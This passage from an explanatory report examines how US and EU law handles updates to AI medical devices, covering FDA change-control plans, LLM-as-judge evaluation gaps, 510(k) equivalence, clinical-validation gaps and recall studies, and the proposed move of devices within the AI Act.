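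Much depended on the definition of "non-inferior", which allowed a drop of ten percentage points. That is a wide margin for an algorithm that finds only about four in ten patients. If each new version were compared only with the one before it, several small losses could add up, as they could under the AI Act's rules on repeated updates. The fixed minimum of 30% limits that decline, but a version that fell from 41% to 32% would still be above it.

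The plan's tests also covered a limited range of patients and equipment. The scans came from 23 scanner models, but hospitals had collected them between 2005 and 2018, so passing the tests is little evidence of how the software performs on scanners introduced since then. About 86% of the patients were white. Both versions detected the disease in only 11.8% of the patients who had it and whose lung capacity was still nearly normal. The new version passed because it was no worse than the old one for this group, although early diagnosis is hardest in these patients.

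Plans are harder to write for generative AI, because nobody can list all the outputs in advance. Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and may use those judgments to choose which update to release. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on plans calls for well-justified reference standards and separate test data, but sets no validation thresholds for models used as judges. It proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen this way. Otherwise, a company could satisfy its plan with a test that measures only how highly the judging model rates the answers.

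### Significant changes in EU device law

EU device law has no general equivalent of the American plan. For the highest-risk devices, the outside body that issued the certificate must approve any change that "could affect" safety and performance. The phrase lacks the American word "significantly", so a literal reading would cover almost every retraining.

MDCG 2020-3, the best-known EU guidance on device changes, deals more narrowly with devices certified under the older directives. These can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, as long as their design and intended purpose don't change significantly. The guidance generally treats a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic feature as significant, but not a bug fix or a security update.

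If the head scan algorithm had such a certificate, retraining it would probably count as changing the algorithm, and using it on children would change its purpose. Either change could end the device's transition period, and the company would then need a certificate under the current regulation before selling the new version. Adding support for another scanner would be harder to classify, since it might only change how the software reads files. Like the AI Act's grace period, the transition period gives a company a reason not to improve an old product.

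### Approvals and clinical tests

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The share may have risen since, because the FDA's final guidance on these plans appeared only that December. The figure doesn't measure how many makers without a plan retrained their algorithms and decided that the change was insignificant.

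The 510(k) procedure has had a larger effect on testing. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) reports that 1,247 devices were on the FDA's list in December 2025 and that about 94% of them came through this procedure. A maker that shows substantial equivalence to an older device doesn't have to run a new trial on patients. If the older device was never tested in a trial either, the new device and any later device that relies on it can also lack trial evidence. The 2022 statute limits one form of this problem by letting a competitor claim equivalence only to the version of a device that the FDA reviewed, not to one that its maker later changed under a plan.

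Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, looked for clinical performance studies in the public records of 903 devices. They found studies for about half of the devices. For another quarter, the records stated that no study had been done, and the rest gave no information. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. A later article, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, applied a stricter standard, counting only devices tested for whether patients fared better, not just for whether the algorithm was accurate.

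That standard is too strict for some products. Software that measures the size of a heart chamber can save a doctor's time without changing anyone's survival, and comparing its results with expert measurements may be enough. The standard is more reasonable for an algorithm that influences who gets surgery. Makers of products described as "without clinical testing" may still have tested their algorithms on stored data or in the laboratory.

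### What the recall studies found

If untested devices fail more often, we would expect them to be recalled more often. Two studies looked for this pattern in nearly the same set of devices.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database. They found that 60 devices (6.3%) had been recalled, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. After adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, the researchers found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (uncertainty range 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices made by publicly traded companies.

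*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed the 903 devices from the earlier study of clinical evidence.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None conducted | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were recalled at three times the rate of those with one, but much of this difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. They accepted an association if there was at least an 80% probability that it was in the stated direction, which is a fairly lenient threshold.

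Whether the device included hardware mattered more. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. A maker may recall a scanner for a faulty cable or an overheating part, which a clinical study of its algorithm wouldn't reveal.

The definition of a recall also affects the results. Lee and colleagues counted each combination of a recall number and a device as one recall, so their 182 recalls came from only 60 devices. They left out software updates that the makers hadn't labelled as recalls. A company that fixed its algorithm through such an update would therefore look safer than one that recalled its product for the same fault.

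These associations don't show that the wording of the law caused the missing studies or the recalls. Nearly all the devices went through the same procedure, yet only about half the makers reported a clinical study, so other factors must matter too, as in the road vehicle cases. A large company may also have more devices in use and a better system for finding faults, which would lead to more recalls even if its products were no worse.

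The wording explains why a maker could lawfully omit a study. Researchers would need to compare similar products before and after a rule change to estimate how many more studies a different definition would have produced. The January 2026 revision is such a change, but the heart risk scores that benefit from it may never appear on the FDA's list, because their makers no longer have to submit them. Researchers would have to find those products through hospitals or developers.

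### Moving medical devices within the AI Act

The European Commission's device reform of December 2025 would move medical devices to the section of the AI Act that already covers machinery, where the high-risk requirements apply only through product law. Parliament's public health committee has since proposed changes that largely retain the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The reform isn't yet law, and in November 2026 Manis still described both the AI Act and device law as applying to medical AI.

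The case for the move is stronger than it was for machinery. Device law already requires manufacturers to evaluate clinical evidence and monitor their products after sale, and outside bodies assess most diagnostic software. However, device law covers bias less directly than the AI Act does. If the head scan algorithm worked worse for one ethnic group, a clinical evaluation might miss it unless someone had decided to report results by group.

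In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband warned against taking medical devices out of the AI Act while attention is on the wider reform. The association has a financial interest in the outcome because it represents German testing companies, which earn money from outside assessments. Its concern is still reasonable, because the effect of the change depends on rules that the Commission would have to write later. Until those rules applied, a manufacturer would have to meet only the requirements of device law, even if its algorithm remained high-risk under the AI Act's definition.
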